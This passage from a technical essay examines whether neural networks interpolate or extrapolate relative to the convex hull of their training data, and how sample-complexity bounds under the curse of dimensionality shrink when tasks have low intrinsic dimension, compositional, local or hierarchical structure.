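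Yousefzadeh then measured how far each test image was from the hull by finding the closest blend of training images. The best blend used few images, 26 of the 50,000 in one case. The diameter of the CIFAR-10 hull, which is the distance between the two training images furthest apart, is 13,621 units. Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021) report in *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* that test images lie between 1 and 27 per cent of that diameter from the hull, with an average of 10 per cent, and call this extrapolation relatively modest.

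Expressing the distances as a percentage of the diameter makes them look smaller than they are. The diameter is about 13,600 units, close to the maximum possible, which is the 14,134 units between an entirely black image and an entirely white one. Two randomly chosen training images are 4,838 units apart on average, and the closest pair is 701 apart. Ten per cent of the diameter is about 1,360 units, which is more than a quarter of the average distance between two training images and nearly twice the smallest.

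Images outside the convex hull can differ in how far they are from it. When Yousefzadeh shuffled the pixels of all the images, the test images remained outside the hull but were much further from it. Images made of random pixel values were even further away. Yousefzadeh describes the increase from shuffling as "orders of magnitude", which cannot be right. A random image is typically about 4,080 units from the average of the random training images, which is in the hull. Random images are therefore at most about three times as far from the hull as real test images, and shuffled images are closer than random ones.

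Distances to convex hulls can also identify what an image shows. Yousefzadeh reports earlier work with Furong Huang on MNIST, in which each of the ten digits had its own hull. Distances to the ten hulls, measured with 100 wavelet coefficients per image, were enough to predict the right digit for more than 98.5 per cent of test images.

### Does it help to be inside?

If p is the share of test inputs inside the hull, overall accuracy is p times the accuracy inside plus (1 − p) times the accuracy outside. Overall accuracy and accuracy outside can differ by at most p, which is one percentage point when 1 per cent of test inputs are inside. No CIFAR-10 test image is inside the hull in pixel space, so a network with 90 per cent test accuracy has 90 per cent accuracy outside the hull.

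Yousefzadeh and Mollick also moved each CIFAR-10 test image from outside the hull to the nearest point in it, on the surface. A trained network's accuracy fell from above 90 per cent on the original images to 33 per cent on the new ones. The new images were vague blends that a person would struggle to name, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of being in the hull. It does show that being in the hull is not enough to make an input easy to classify.

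There is evidence from smaller, mostly lower-dimensional problems that classifiers are more accurate on test points inside the hull. In *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020) trained three standard classifiers, none of them a neural network, on each of 109 public classification datasets with between 2 and 3,758 measurements per example. They scored test points inside and outside the hull separately using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed members of a class and false alarms. Logistic regression scored 0.82 inside and 0.78 outside, a support vector machine 0.85 and 0.76, and a random forest 0.88 and 0.82.

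The accuracy gap between points inside and outside the hull is consistent but modest, and the hull may not be the cause. Points inside tend to be in the crowded middle of the data, near training examples, while points outside are at the edges. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that a model may do better on a point just outside the hull than on one in a sparsely sampled region inside, but they still regard points outside as generally harder in practice.

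Yousefzadeh and Mollick suggest that deep networks have an advantage where extrapolation is substantial. As an example where it is slight, they give a dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO, on which a simple model beat deep networks in a 2018 competition. Only 54 per cent of its test points lie outside the hull, at an average distance of 1.5 per cent of the diameter. But one table of financial records also differs from a few image collections in other ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the hull.

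### Interpolation on a latent manifold

*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) accepts that test images lie outside the convex hull of the training data in pixel and feature space, but questions whether those are the right coordinates. Bonnasse-Gahot trained networks of several sizes on MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with 128 neurons in its last hidden layer, and investigated how few numbers could describe those neurons' activity.

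The method used an autoencoder, a second network that compresses its input through a narrow bottleneck and then tries to reconstruct it. The bottleneck held 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers. Bonnasse-Gahot fed the reconstructed activity back into the original network and measured its accuracy. If accuracy did not drop, the bottleneck had kept the information the network needed. On artificial data with a known intrinsic dimension, this procedure recovered that dimension. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to match the original accuracy, and more accurate networks needed fewer.

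When images were represented by these numbers, almost all test images fell inside the hull of the training images for bottlenecks of 2, 4 or 8 numbers, and about half did for a bottleneck of 16. Bonnasse-Gahot concludes that ordinary networks do interpolate, even by the hull definition. A year earlier, Yousefzadeh and Mollick had written that there was no evidence of any feature space in which test images fall inside the hull.

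The shares inside the hull are about what you would expect from the number of dimensions and the size of the training set. For Gaussian data, surrounding a typical new input takes at least about 430 examples in 8 dimensions and at least about 32,000 in 16. The training sets held 50,000 images or more, so once eight numbers are enough to describe the network's activity, test images are likely to fall inside the hull whatever the network has learned. The more informative finding is that eight numbers are enough to preserve the network's accuracy.

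At 16 dimensions, half the test images were inside the hull and half outside, so Bonnasse-Gahot could compare the effects of membership and distance. Networks were more likely to label an image correctly if it was closer to a training image. In a statistical model that predicted correctness from membership and distance to the nearest training image, distance contributed more. Membership helped somewhat for one family of networks on MNIST, but not reliably for the other networks and datasets. With some distance measures, the pattern for distance did not hold for one family of networks on CIFAR-10, which performed poorly anyway. All the networks were small and the datasets easy, so the result may not apply to much larger networks.

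This fits a view that Bonnasse-Gahot attributes to François Chollet, who calls what neural networks do "local generalization". On this view, a network's performance does not drop suddenly at the edge of the hull, and an input inside the hull can still cause errors if it is far from every training example.

Chollet's account also rests on the manifold hypothesis, the idea that natural data lie on or near a curved surface, possibly of many dimensions, that has far fewer dimensions than the space around it. As Freeborn describes Chollet's position, the relevant interpolation takes place along this manifold. Networks learn to unfold the surface so that simple interpolation between neighbouring examples works. In the film of the white dot, a straight line between two frames passes through pictures with two grey dots, while a path along the manifold passes through frames with the dot at positions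 in between.

Freeborn thinks both sides are probably right, because most predictions by deep networks are close to interpolation on the manifold but count as extrapolation under the convex hull definition. Freeborn adds that networks probably extrapolate poorly beyond the manifold.

The two descriptions are compatible, since they use different coordinates for the same images. But "interpolation on the manifold" predicts success only if someone can locate the manifold without checking which inputs the network gets right. Otherwise, any correct answer could count as being on the manifold and any mistake as being off it. Bonnasse-Gahot's autoencoder partly meets this requirement, because it was trained only on the neurons' activity on the training set, not on the labels. That activity, however, comes from a network that has already learned the task. The account therefore describes the result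 of successful learning but does not explain how a network finds suitable coordinates from a feasible number of examples.

### Cases where the hull misleads

Suppose temperature across a map is an affine function of position, meaning a constant plus a fixed multiple of each of the two coordinates. Exact readings from three weather stations that are not in a straight line determine the function's three unknown numbers. The predicted temperature is then exact everywhere, including in a village 500 kilometres outside the triangle the stations form.

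An affine function in d dimensions has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 exact examples determine it everywhere, provided they do not all lie in a flat subspace of lower dimension. In 100 dimensions, this takes 101 examples. If the inputs are Gaussian, a new input at the typical distance from the centre has less than one chance in 10^21 of falling inside the convex hull of those examples, but the learner still predicts its output exactly. The learner must know that the function is affine. If the example outputs contained errors, the prediction errors would also grow with distance from the centre.

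A learner can also be wrong at inputs inside the hull, even in one dimension. Suppose the training inputs are 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and the label of x is sin(100πx). All 101 labels are zero, so a learner that always predicts zero fits them all. But the true function reaches 1 or −1 between each pair of neighboring training inputs, so the learner is wrong at nearly every new input between 0 and 1, even though all of these inputs are inside the hull.

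The new inputs in this example are also within 0.005 of a training input, so closeness to the data does not guarantee accuracy either. Closeness helps only when the function changes little over the typical gap between examples. Bonnasse-Gahot's finding about distance therefore depends on the fact that images close together in a trained network's feature space usually have the same correct label.

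Neural networks that fit the same training data can also classify points inside the hull differently. Yousefzadeh trained small networks to separate two classes of points in a plane. With 30 neurons, three training procedures all separated the training points perfectly but produced slightly different class boundaries, both inside and outside the hull. Networks with 50 to 200 neurons had more separate boundaries in both regions.

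In other cases, a point inside the hull may have no correct label. The average of a training photograph of a cat and one of a lorry is inside the hull by definition, but it looks like a double exposure, and a person might reasonably refuse to call it either. Yousefzadeh and Mollick mention a training method that averages pairs of images and their labels in the same way. Whoever designs the training then decides the label for a blend, because the original labels do not include one.

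Finally, whether an input falls inside the hull can depend on how the data are represented. If 99 training numbers and a new number come from the same continuous distribution, the new number is inside the hull 98 per cent of the time. Storing each number t with its square, as the pair (t, t²), places the data on a parabola. No point on a parabola is a weighted average of other points on it, so every new input is now outside the hull, even though the square adds no information and a learner could ignore it.

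Bonnasse-Gahot gives a similar example with two artificial neurons that respond to a position on a line. Each neuron responds most strongly at its own preferred position and more weakly on either side. On the line, positions between two training positions are inside the hull. But when one neuron's activity is plotted against the other's, the same positions form a curve that bends away from the straight segment between the training points, so they are all outside the hull.

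### A predicted limit for language models

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, use the hull to help predict where language models will fail. They place a task beyond a model's "Novelty Horizon" if it requires an output outside the convex hull of the training data, causal reasoning that the model has not picked up from its training text, or information from after the training period. They expect performance to decline gradually as tasks approach the horizon and to collapse suddenly beyond it, even with a larger model, more training data or better prompts.

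Researchers asked GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model since superseded, to write programs that would generate realistic measurements of a short circuit protected by diodes, which limit the voltage. One request gave only the nominal voltages and currents, and another gave the full laboratory procedure. The researchers compared the results with measurements from their own earlier experiment. With a 2.5-volt supply, the real circuit settled at about 0.91 volts and 8.5 amperes. The program written without the procedure produced 2.5 volts and 50 amperes, and the one written with it produced 0.05 volts and 4.9 amperes.

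The model failed to reproduce the measurements, but the test does not show that the hull was the reason. Kimuya and colleagues say the task meets all three of their conditions, so any of the three could have caused the failure. In the case without the procedure, the prompt did not mention the diodes, so no reader could have worked out that they would hold the voltage down.

Their argument that the task is outside the hull is also verbal: they reason that no mixture of textbook examples about resistors, diodes and noise could reproduce the real measurements. Their definition requires "an appropriate vector space", but they do not specify one, and the parabola example shows that the choice of space can reverse the conclusion.

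One of their results contradicts the prediction. They expected reasonable performance below 0.3 volts, where they place the circuit's behaviour inside the horizon because it follows ordinary Ohm's law, which textbooks cover thoroughly. But in the data from the program written with the procedure, all of which were below 0.3 volts, the voltage tended to fall as the current rose, with correlations of −0.77 and −0.71. In a simple resistor, voltage rises with current.

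Kimuya and colleagues put most weight on another difference between the real and generated data. In the generated data, the recorded resistance equals voltage divided by current almost perfectly, whereas in the real data it is off by about 0.006 ohms. They take the near-perfect match to mean that the model does not understand measurement noise. But they also say that the resistance was calculated from the measured voltage and current, so noise in those measurements could not cause a mismatch. The error in the real data must have some other source, such as rounding.

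The larger problem is that, even if the experiment had gone exactly as predicted, the condition might not separate the tasks that language models fail from those they complete. Balestriero and colleagues found few or no test images inside the hull when they represented each image with only 30 numbers, and language models typically use hundreds or thousands for each piece of text. If text behaves similarly, almost every request is outside the hull, including the routine ones that models handle well, and the condition would predict collapse nearly everywhere.

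In a space with far fewer dimensions, like the one inside Bonnasse-Gahot's autoencoder, some tasks might fall inside the convex hull and others outside. To test the prediction there, researchers would have to fix the space before seeing the model's results and compute which tasks fall inside the hull. They would also have to compare tasks inside and outside the hull that are equally far from the nearest training example. Otherwise, a difference in performance could be due to distance, as it may be in Barbiero and colleagues' datasets.

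## How many samples does it take to learn an arbitrary function in high dimension?

If each coordinate of a ten-dimensional input runs from 0 to 1, the possible inputs fill a cube with 1,024 corners. With one example at each corner, the convex hull of the examples is the whole cube, so every new input falls inside it. Even so, the labels at the corners barely constrain the label at the centre.

The curse of dimensionality therefore has a second form, in which the examples fail to determine an arbitrary function even at new inputs inside their convex hull. This form is the stronger of the two, because heavy-tailed data or widely spread training inputs can bring new inputs inside the hull with relatively few examples, but neither is enough to determine the function.

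### Lipschitz functions and smoothness

The limit on how fast temperature can change between weather stations was a Lipschitz condition, the mildest standard limit on a function's rate of change. A function is 1-Lipschitz if its values at any two inputs differ by at most the distance between those inputs.

The counting is simplest if distance means the largest difference in any coordinate. This distance is never more than the ordinary distance, so a function that is Lipschitz in this sense is also Lipschitz in the ordinary sense, and a bound proved for the first class holds for the second. With this distance, the centre of the cube is 0.5 from every corner. If all 1,024 corner labels are zero, the label at the centre can be anything from −0.5 to 0.5.

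Stricter conditions also limit how fast the slope changes, how fast that rate of change changes, and so on. A function has smoothness s if its first s derivatives exist and stay within fixed bounds. Smoothness 1 is roughly the Lipschitz condition, and a larger s requires a smoother function.

### A bump in every cell

Suppose a learner wants its prediction to be within 0.1 of the truth at every input. The unit cube divides into 5^d cells with sides of 0.2, five along each coordinate. Each cell can hold a bump that is zero at the cell's boundary and rises to 0.1 at its centre. This is the greatest height a 1-Lipschitz bump can reach, because the centre is 0.1 from the boundary. Each bump can point up or down independently.

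If the learner has fewer than 5^d samples, at least one cell contains none. The value at that cell's centre could be 0.1 or −0.1, and the samples would be the same either way. Any prediction there is therefore off by at least 0.1 in one of the two cases. So the learner needs at least 5^d samples to guarantee an error below 0.1, which is about 10 million in 10 dimensions and 10^70 in 100. With one sample at each cell's centre, 5^d samples are also enough to guarantee an error of at most 0.1, because the learner can copy each centre's value across its cell.

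*Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates the same idea with a function that has one bump in each of the cube's 2^d quadrants. A learner that has not sampled most of the quadrants makes a constant error.

The hard function can be chosen before the learner collects any samples. Suppose a coin toss decides the direction of each bump. Whatever samples the learner then collects, it will on average get the direction wrong in half of the empty cells. With a million samples in 10 dimensions, almost 90 per cent of the cells are empty.

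Settling for a small average error over the cube does not help if the sample positions are fixed beforehand, as Krieg and Ullrich (2026) show in *Approximation of Functions*. They take the function whose value at each point is the distance to the nearest sample. This function and its negative are both 1-Lipschitz and zero at every sample, so no learner can tell them apart. In high dimension nearly every point of the cube is far from all the samples, so the function's average is almost as large as it would be if every point were as far away as possible. Keeping the average error to 0.1 then takes at least 5^d/e samples, or 3 × 10^69 at d = 100. Krieg and Ullrich prove a rougher bound of (1/(8ε))^d for an average error of ε, which applies even to estimating only the function's mean.

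If a function's values lie between −1 and 1, the average of n random samples estimates its mean with a typical error of at most 1/√n in any number of dimensions, so 10,000 samples are enough for an error of 0.01. This is why a modest test set can measure a classifier's accuracy on photographs with thousands of pixels. Learning the classifier is harder because it requires finding a value for every possible photograph, rather than estimating a single number.

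### Stone's rate

The labels in the bump argument were exact, but real labels contain errors. The minimax rate is the fastest rate at which any learner can reduce its error on the hardest function in a class. Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, found this rate for functions of smoothness s with noisy labels. The average squared error falls in proportion to

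n^(−2s/(2s+d)),

where n is the number of examples. For the largest error at any input, the rate is slower by a logarithmic factor.

The exponent comes from balancing two errors that depend on cell size. A learner can cut the cube into cells of side h and predict the average label in each. A cell contains about n × h^d examples, so averaging leaves a squared error from noise of about 1/(n × h^d). Averaging also ignores the function's variation within the cell, which adds a squared error of about h^(2s). (For s above 1, the learner has to fit a polynomial in each cell instead of an average.) Smaller cells increase the first error and reduce the second. The two are equal when h is n^(−1/(2s+d)), which gives a squared error of about n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

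No learner can beat this rate, because the function can again have bumps in the cells that too few examples would fail to detect. For a squared error of 0.01 at s = 1, the cells have sides of 0.1, so there are 10^d of them. Detecting a bump of height 0.1 under noise of size 1 takes about 100 examples in its cell, so the total is about 10^(d+2). For general s, ignoring constant factors, the total is 10^(2+d/s).

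| Smoothness | d = 10 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | 10^12 | 10^102 |
| s = 2 | 10^7 | 10^52 |
| s = d/2 | 10^4 | 10^4 |

Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026), in *The Mathematics of AI Winters*, solve the formula for the number of dimensions a given dataset can handle. With 10,000 examples, s = 2 and a squared error of 0.01, that number is four.

The bound also holds for classification. *Multi-Observation Regression* (2018) applies Stone's result to yes-or-no labels where the probability of "yes" is a Lipschitz function of the input. For any method of estimating that probability, the squared error is at least on the order of n^(−2/(2+d)) for some such function.

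For smoothness to remove the problem, as the bottom row of the table suggests it can, s has to grow in proportion to d. A function of 3,072 pixel values would then need more than 1,500 bounded derivatives, which *Geometric Deep Learning* calls unrealistic and Favero calls implausible.

### What the ignored constants hide

Stone's theorem holds d fixed while n grows, so the factor in front of the rate can depend on d in any way. The table's figures may therefore be far too high or far too low.

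The figure of 10^102 is far too high. Any function on the cube is a sum of waves, each with a frequency along every coordinate. Fast waves can have only a little weight in a 1-Lipschitz function, because more would make it too steep. In 100 dimensions, about 2 × 10^13 slow waves are enough to reproduce any such function with a squared error of at most 0.0092. If the labels lie between 0 and 1 and the learner estimates the weights of these waves from 3 × 10^16 random examples, the errors in the estimates add less than 0.0008 to the squared error, so the total is below 0.01.

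That is still out of reach, but it is about 85 orders of magnitude below the table's figure. It does not contradict the 3 × 10^69 for fixed sample positions, because that figure assumes a function built around the samples. A function chosen before the random draw cannot be near zero at almost every sample and large almost everywhere else. Stone's rate describes how error falls once it is already very small. In 100 dimensions, bumps of height 0.1 fill so little of their cells that they barely affect the average squared error. They do affect the largest error, so the 5^d count still holds for that criterion. The wave method also becomes infeasible for tighter targets, since a squared error of 0.001 requires more than 10^30 waves.

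The figure of 10^4 for very smooth functions is too low, at least for a learner that has to be accurate at every input. Erich Novak and Henryk Woźniakowski considered functions whose derivatives of every order are at most 1. Krieg and Ullrich sketch the proof that learning even these takes 2^(d/2) samples when d is even. They pair up the coordinates and form the sums x₁ + x₂, x₃ + x₄ and so on. Multiplying together different subsets of these sums gives 2^(d/2) products, and any weighted total of the products is a candidate function. Requiring a candidate to be zero at n samples puts n equations on the 2^(d/2) weights. If there are fewer samples than weights, some candidate is zero at every sample but not everywhere.

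We can scale this candidate so that its largest absolute value is 1. Each sum runs from 0 to 2, and the candidate changes at a constant rate as any one sum varies, so its slope never exceeds 1 in absolute value. The same reasoning bounds its higher derivatives by 1. The candidate and its negative therefore both belong to the class, and a learner cannot tell them apart from the samples. No learner can guarantee an error below 1, the error it would get by always answering zero. At d = 100, this holds for any learner with fewer than 2^50 samples, or about 10^15.

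Even when the rate does not depend on d, the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with d. For functions with bounded mixed derivatives, meaning up to s derivatives in every coordinate at once, a method by Sergei Smolyak has an error that falls faster than n^(−α) for every α below s, in any dimension. But this class contains Novak and Woźniakowski's functions, so at d = 100 the largest error cannot fall below 1 with fewer than 10^15 samples.

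*Uniform recovery of high-dimensional C^r-functions* (2018) gives a sample count for functions with r bounded derivatives. When r is even, the number of samples needed for an error of ε at every input is of the order of (d^(r/2)/ε)^(d/r), which equals d^(d/2) times (1/ε)^(d/r). Increasing r reduces the second factor but does not change the first.

Smoothness can still help. Krieg and Ullrich describe a class of infinitely smooth functions, bounded in a slightly different way, that avoids the curse of dimensionality. For average squared error, the known lower bound on the number of samples for a class closely related to Novak and Woźniakowski's is only 2^(d/24), with the exponent rounded down to a whole number. This is 16 samples at d = 100 but about four billion at d = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST digit.

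### Why local methods meet the bound head-on

Some learners predict mainly from the training examples nearest to the new input. The simplest is the nearest-neighbour rule. Kernel methods add up many bumps, usually Gaussian, each centred on a training example and multiplied by a learned weight. Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux (2005), in *The Curse of Dimensionality for Local Kernel Machines*, argue that all such methods are limited because each example informs the learner only about its surroundings.

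In high dimension, a neighbourhood large enough to contain data is no longer local. Suppose the data are spread evenly through the unit cube and the learner averages over the nearest 1 per cent. A cube containing 1 per cent of the data has sides of 0.63 in 10 dimensions and 0.955 in 100, which is nearly the whole range of every coordinate. For a common family of kernel methods, Bengio and colleagues give an error proportional to n^(−4/(4+d)), which is Stone's rate at s = 2. If 1,000 examples are enough in one dimension, the same accuracy takes about 250 million in 10 dimensions and 10^62 in 100, again ignoring constants.

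Distances also concentrate in high dimension, so the nearest training point is not much closer than the farthest. The squared distance between two random points is a sum of d contributions, and when d is large the high and low contributions tend to cancel. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) discusses this effect and gives 55.4 units as the longest distance in a unit cube of 3,072 dimensions. Two random points in that cube are about 22.6 units apart, with a standard deviation of only 0.24. Of 50,000 random training points, the nearest to a new point is about 21.7 units away and the farthest about 23.6. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar state that, for Gaussian data, the relative gap between the smallest and largest distances shrinks to zero as d grows, provided that the number of points grows more slowly than exponentially in d.

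Real photographs are not spread out like random points in the cube. Among 50,000 random points in 3,072 dimensions, even the closest of the 1.25 billion pairs would be about 94 per cent as far apart as an average pair. CIFAR-10 images have the same number of dimensions, but the closest pair of training images is only 14 per cent as far apart as the average pair, though those two images may be near-duplicates. Distances between photographs are therefore more informative than the ambient dimension implies.

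Bengio and colleagues emphasise that the difficulty depends on how much the function varies, not on dimension as such. They use the result that a sum of k Gaussian bumps of equal width changes sign at most 2k times along any straight line. If a line crosses the true boundary between two classes 19 times, the learner needs at least 10 bumps, and so at least 10 training examples. A local learner therefore needs more examples to fit a wave with more crests, even if the wave is regular and simple to describe.

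Their strongest example is parity. The input is a string of d zeros and ones, and the label indicates whether the number of ones is even. Changing any single digit reverses the label, so an input's closest neighbours always have the opposite label. Bengio and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a kind of kernel classifier, on 4,000 of the 32,768 strings of length 15. It misclassified 90 per cent of 20,000 other strings, which is much worse than chance. Most of the test strings were one digit away from a training string, and the classifier mostly gave them that string's label.

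They also proved that representing parity on strings of length d takes at least 2^(d−1) Gaussian bumps if the bumps have equal width and are centred on input strings. That is half the number of possible strings, or 16,384 for length 15. If the centres can be anywhere, d + 1 bumps along the cube's diagonal are enough, because parity depends only on the number of ones, which determines a string's position along the diagonal. The exponential requirement therefore comes from centring each bump on an example.

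### Every learner, but only in the worst case

The bump argument uses only the fact that a learner given identical samples from two functions makes the same predictions for both, or makes each prediction with the same probability if it uses randomness. The argument therefore applies to deep networks of any size, however they are trained. Computation may be a further obstacle for networks. *Curse of Dimensionality in Neural Network Optimization* (2025) shows that for some Lipschitz functions, an idealised form of gradient training needs time of order at least (1/ε)^((d−2)/4) to bring a shallow network's error below ε.

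For every learner there is a Lipschitz function that it cannot learn from a feasible number of samples, but this does not mean that there is a function no learner can learn. If the function has a particular pattern of bumps, a learner that already assumes that pattern will predict it correctly everywhere without any data. If the function is affine, a learner that assumes so needs only d + 1 exact examples. With a small sample, a learner that does well on some functions in the class must do badly on others.

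The bound therefore depends on the class, which represents what the learner knows before it sees any data. Krieg and Ullrich defend the worst-case approach on these grounds. A user normally wants to learn one function, but if the user knows only that it is Lipschitz, the best guarantee available is the worst case over all Lipschitz functions. Further knowledge shrinks the class and can greatly reduce the bound.

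The mathematics does not show that natural tasks are among the worst cases. Proving that recognising cats needs 5^d photographs would require showing that the labels of photographs vary as freely as bumps with random signs, and they probably don't. *Learning Functions of Few Arbitrary Linear Parameters in High Dimensions* (2010) restates Novak and Woźniakowski's theorem and then notes that functions in real problems often have more structure than the theorem assumes.

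A function can also have simple structure and vary quickly. Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux, in *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines*, point out that parity and the sine function can change direction any number of times, yet a few lines of computer code describe them. A learner that preferred functions with short programs could find either from few examples, without task-specific knowledge. Premise 2 of the argument from high dimension, that data do not determine the answer in regions they do not cover, is thus a theorem for learners that assume only a limit on how fast the function changes, but the theorem does not extend to learners with other preferences.

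## What structure in a task removes the exponential cost?

Under Stone's rate, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the dimension d because an arbitrary function can take a different value in every small cell of the input cube, and the examples have to determine all of those values. A task avoids this exponential growth if far fewer values determine its function, and researchers have proved that several kinds of structure have this effect.

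The counts below use the formula 10^(2+d/s), which gives the number of examples needed to reach a squared error of 0.01 on a function of smoothness s. The formula ignores constant factors, so the counts are useful for comparing structures but not for predicting the size of a real training set.

### Inputs near a low-dimensional surface

A low intrinsic dimension can greatly reduce sample complexity, even though it does little to put new inputs inside the convex hull of the data. The learner needs examples only in the cells where inputs occur. Suppose every input lies on a curve of length one in a 784-dimensional unit cube. Ten cells with sides of 0.1 can cover the curve, so at 100 noisy examples per cell, about 1,000 examples are enough to learn a Lipschitz function, compared with 10^786 for the whole cube.

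Nakada and Imaizumi (2019), in *Adaptive Approximation and Generalization of Deep Neural Network with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, proved a general version of this for deep networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that output zero when their input is negative and pass a positive input on unchanged. Their measure of intrinsic dimension is the Minkowski dimension, which is d if the number of cubes of side ε needed to cover the inputs grows like ε^(-d). This definition applies even to jagged sets. For example, covering the snowflake-shaped Koch curve takes four times as many cubes when the cubes are a third as wide, so its dimension is ln 4/ln 3, or about 1.26.

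With n examples, the squared error falls as n^(-2s/(2s+d)), up to a logarithmic factor, where s is the smoothness of the target function and d is the intrinsic dimension of the inputs. This is Stone's rate with the intrinsic dimension in place of the ambient one. Nakada and Imaizumi also proved that no learner has a faster worst-case rate over functions of smoothness s and input distributions of dimension d.

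For images, using the intrinsic dimension instead of the pixel count reduces the number of examples required by hundreds of orders of magnitude, but that number may still be too large. Nakada and Imaizumi's estimates of MNIST's intrinsic dimension range from 13 to 37, depending on the method. With s = 2, the formula gives 3 × 10^8 examples for 13 dimensions and 3 × 10^20 for 37, compared with 10^394 for all 784 pixels. Even the smallest of these figures is far more than MNIST's 60,000 training images.

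The constants could also be very large. Nakada and Imaizumi's bound on the network's size contains the ambient dimension raised to the power d, which is about 4 × 10^37 for 784 pixels and d = 13. Some surfaces are low-dimensional only at a fine scale. A thread wound tightly through a room is one-dimensional, but someone who could locate its points only to within ten centimetres would have to treat it as filling the room. In the theorem, tight winding increases the constants but doesn't change the rate.

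The designer does not have to know where the surface is. A nearest-neighbour rule adapts to it automatically, because the neighbours of a new input lie on the same surface. According to Nakada and Imaizumi, nearest-neighbour and kernel methods reach similar rates when the surface is smooth or the data spread over it evenly enough, and deep networks do so on rougher sets as well. But in their theorem, the network's size depends on d and s, which nobody knows in advance. A designer could try several sizes and keep the one that does best on held-out data.

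### Functions built from small parts

Even if the inputs fill the whole space, the function itself may be simple. Suppose it combines eight inputs through a tree of seven functions, each of which takes only two inputs. Four functions take the original inputs in pairs, two more take those four results in pairs, and the last takes the results of those two.

At 100 grid values per variable, Bellman's table for an arbitrary function of eight variables has 100^8 entries, while a table for a function of two variables has only 10,000.

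| Inputs | Entries in one full table | Two-input parts | Entries in the tables for all parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10^16 | 7 | 70,000 |
| 64 | 10^128 | 63 | 630,000 |
| 1,024 | 10^2048 | 1,023 | about 10 million |

Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep*, proved the corresponding result for the number of neurons. A shallow network, with a single layer of neurons between input and output, needs on the order of ε^(-n/m) neurons to approximate any function of n inputs with m bounded derivatives to within ε. If the function has the tree's form, a deep network wired like the tree needs on the order of (n − 1)ε^(-2/m). For eight inputs, m = 1 and ε = 0.1, these formulas give 10^8 neurons for the shallow network and 700 for the deep one.

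The proof fits each part separately and then bounds how the errors grow. An error in a lower part carries into the parts above it, but if every part has a bounded slope, it grows by at most a fixed factor at each level. A tree over n inputs has log₂ n levels, so the total growth is at most a power of n.

*Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function* (Schmidt-Hieber, 2017) gives a bound in terms of examples rather than neurons. It assumes that the function is a chain of steps, where each component has smoothness s and depends on at most t outputs of the previous step. When s is at least one, the squared error of a suitable deep network trained on n examples falls as n^(-2s/(2s+t)), up to logarithmic factors. The exponent does not depend on the number of inputs. For the tree with Lipschitz parts, t is 2, and the formula gives 10^4 examples for a squared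 error of 0.01, whereas an arbitrary Lipschitz function of eight inputs takes 10^10. The constant still depends on the number of parts.

Without the assumption, deep networks only match Stone's rate for smooth functions, as *Robust nonparametric regression based on deep ReLU neural networks* (2023) notes in its survey of earlier work. When the assumption holds, they converge faster than some classical methods. Schmidt-Hieber proved this for wavelets, which build a function from fixed local waves in the original coordinates.

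The designer does not need to know which inputs belong together. Schmidt-Hieber starts with a large network and limits the number of non-zero weights. Fitting the data determines which weights those are, but the designer has to choose the limit well. Poggio and colleagues require only that the network's wiring contain the function's tree, though the learner then has to fit all the weights in the larger network.

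Kolmogorov and Arnold proved in the 1950s that every continuous function of many variables is a composition of additions and functions of one variable, so being a composition is not in itself a restriction. This doesn't contradict the lower bounds, because the one-variable functions are generally so rough that s is too small for the rate to be useful. The parts must each be smooth and depend on few variables. Schmidt-Hieber says only that it is "conceivable" that the problems on which neural networks do well have this form.

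### Local patches and hierarchies

A more specific assumption, suited to images, is that the label depends on small patches of neighbouring pixels. Convolutional networks build in this assumption. Each neuron in the first layer receives one small patch, and neurons at different positions share the same weights.

Favero analysed convolutional networks in the limit of infinite width, where training becomes equivalent to a kernel method and the learning curve is easier to calculate. If the target function is a sum of functions of small patches, the exponent β of the learning curve depends on the size of the network's patches, not the size of the image. Sharing weights between positions does not change the exponent, so the gain comes from locality. Poggio and colleagues trained two five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one with shared weights and one with separate weights at every position.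 Both clearly outperformed networks in which every neuron receives the whole image.

The patches must be small for this to help much. With s = 2, Stone's formula gives about 3 million examples for a function of nine pixels and 3 × 10^14 for a function of 25. Favero found that deep convolutional networks in this limit adapt to the target. The rate depends on the patch size if the target depends only on small patches, and on the dimension of the whole image if the target depends on all the pixels jointly. Favero also considered targets that are themselves random deep convolutional networks of infinite width. These targets are hierarchical but still too varied to learn efficiently in high dimension.

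In this case the designer supplies the structure by deciding which pixels count as neighbours. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way would lose no information, and a network without built-in locality would learn as well as before, but a convolutional network would lose its advantage.

The later chapters of Favero's thesis concern hierarchies in the data, modelled by probabilistic context-free grammars. In these grammars, a symbol at the top of a tree expands at random into a group of lower-level symbols, each of those expands in turn, and the bottom row is the data. For example, suppose each level has ten possible symbols, and each symbol can expand into any of four pairs. After ten levels of expansion, the bottom row is a string of 1,024 symbols. There are more than 10^616 possible strings, but only 400 rules.

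Favero shows that diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step, can learn such grammars from strings alone, using a number of examples that grows as a power of the string length d. This is possible because two pairs with the same parent are interchangeable, so they occur in similar surroundings. Grouping pairs by their surroundings reveals one level of rules, and the same procedure then applies to the next level up. The statistical link between a pair and its surroundings weakens by a roughly constant factor per level. A binary tree over d symbols has only log₂ d levels, so the total weakening is a power of d.

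Power-law growth can still be steep, since d^4 is about 10^12 for a string of 1,024 symbols. These grammars are also far simpler than a natural language.

### Known symmetries

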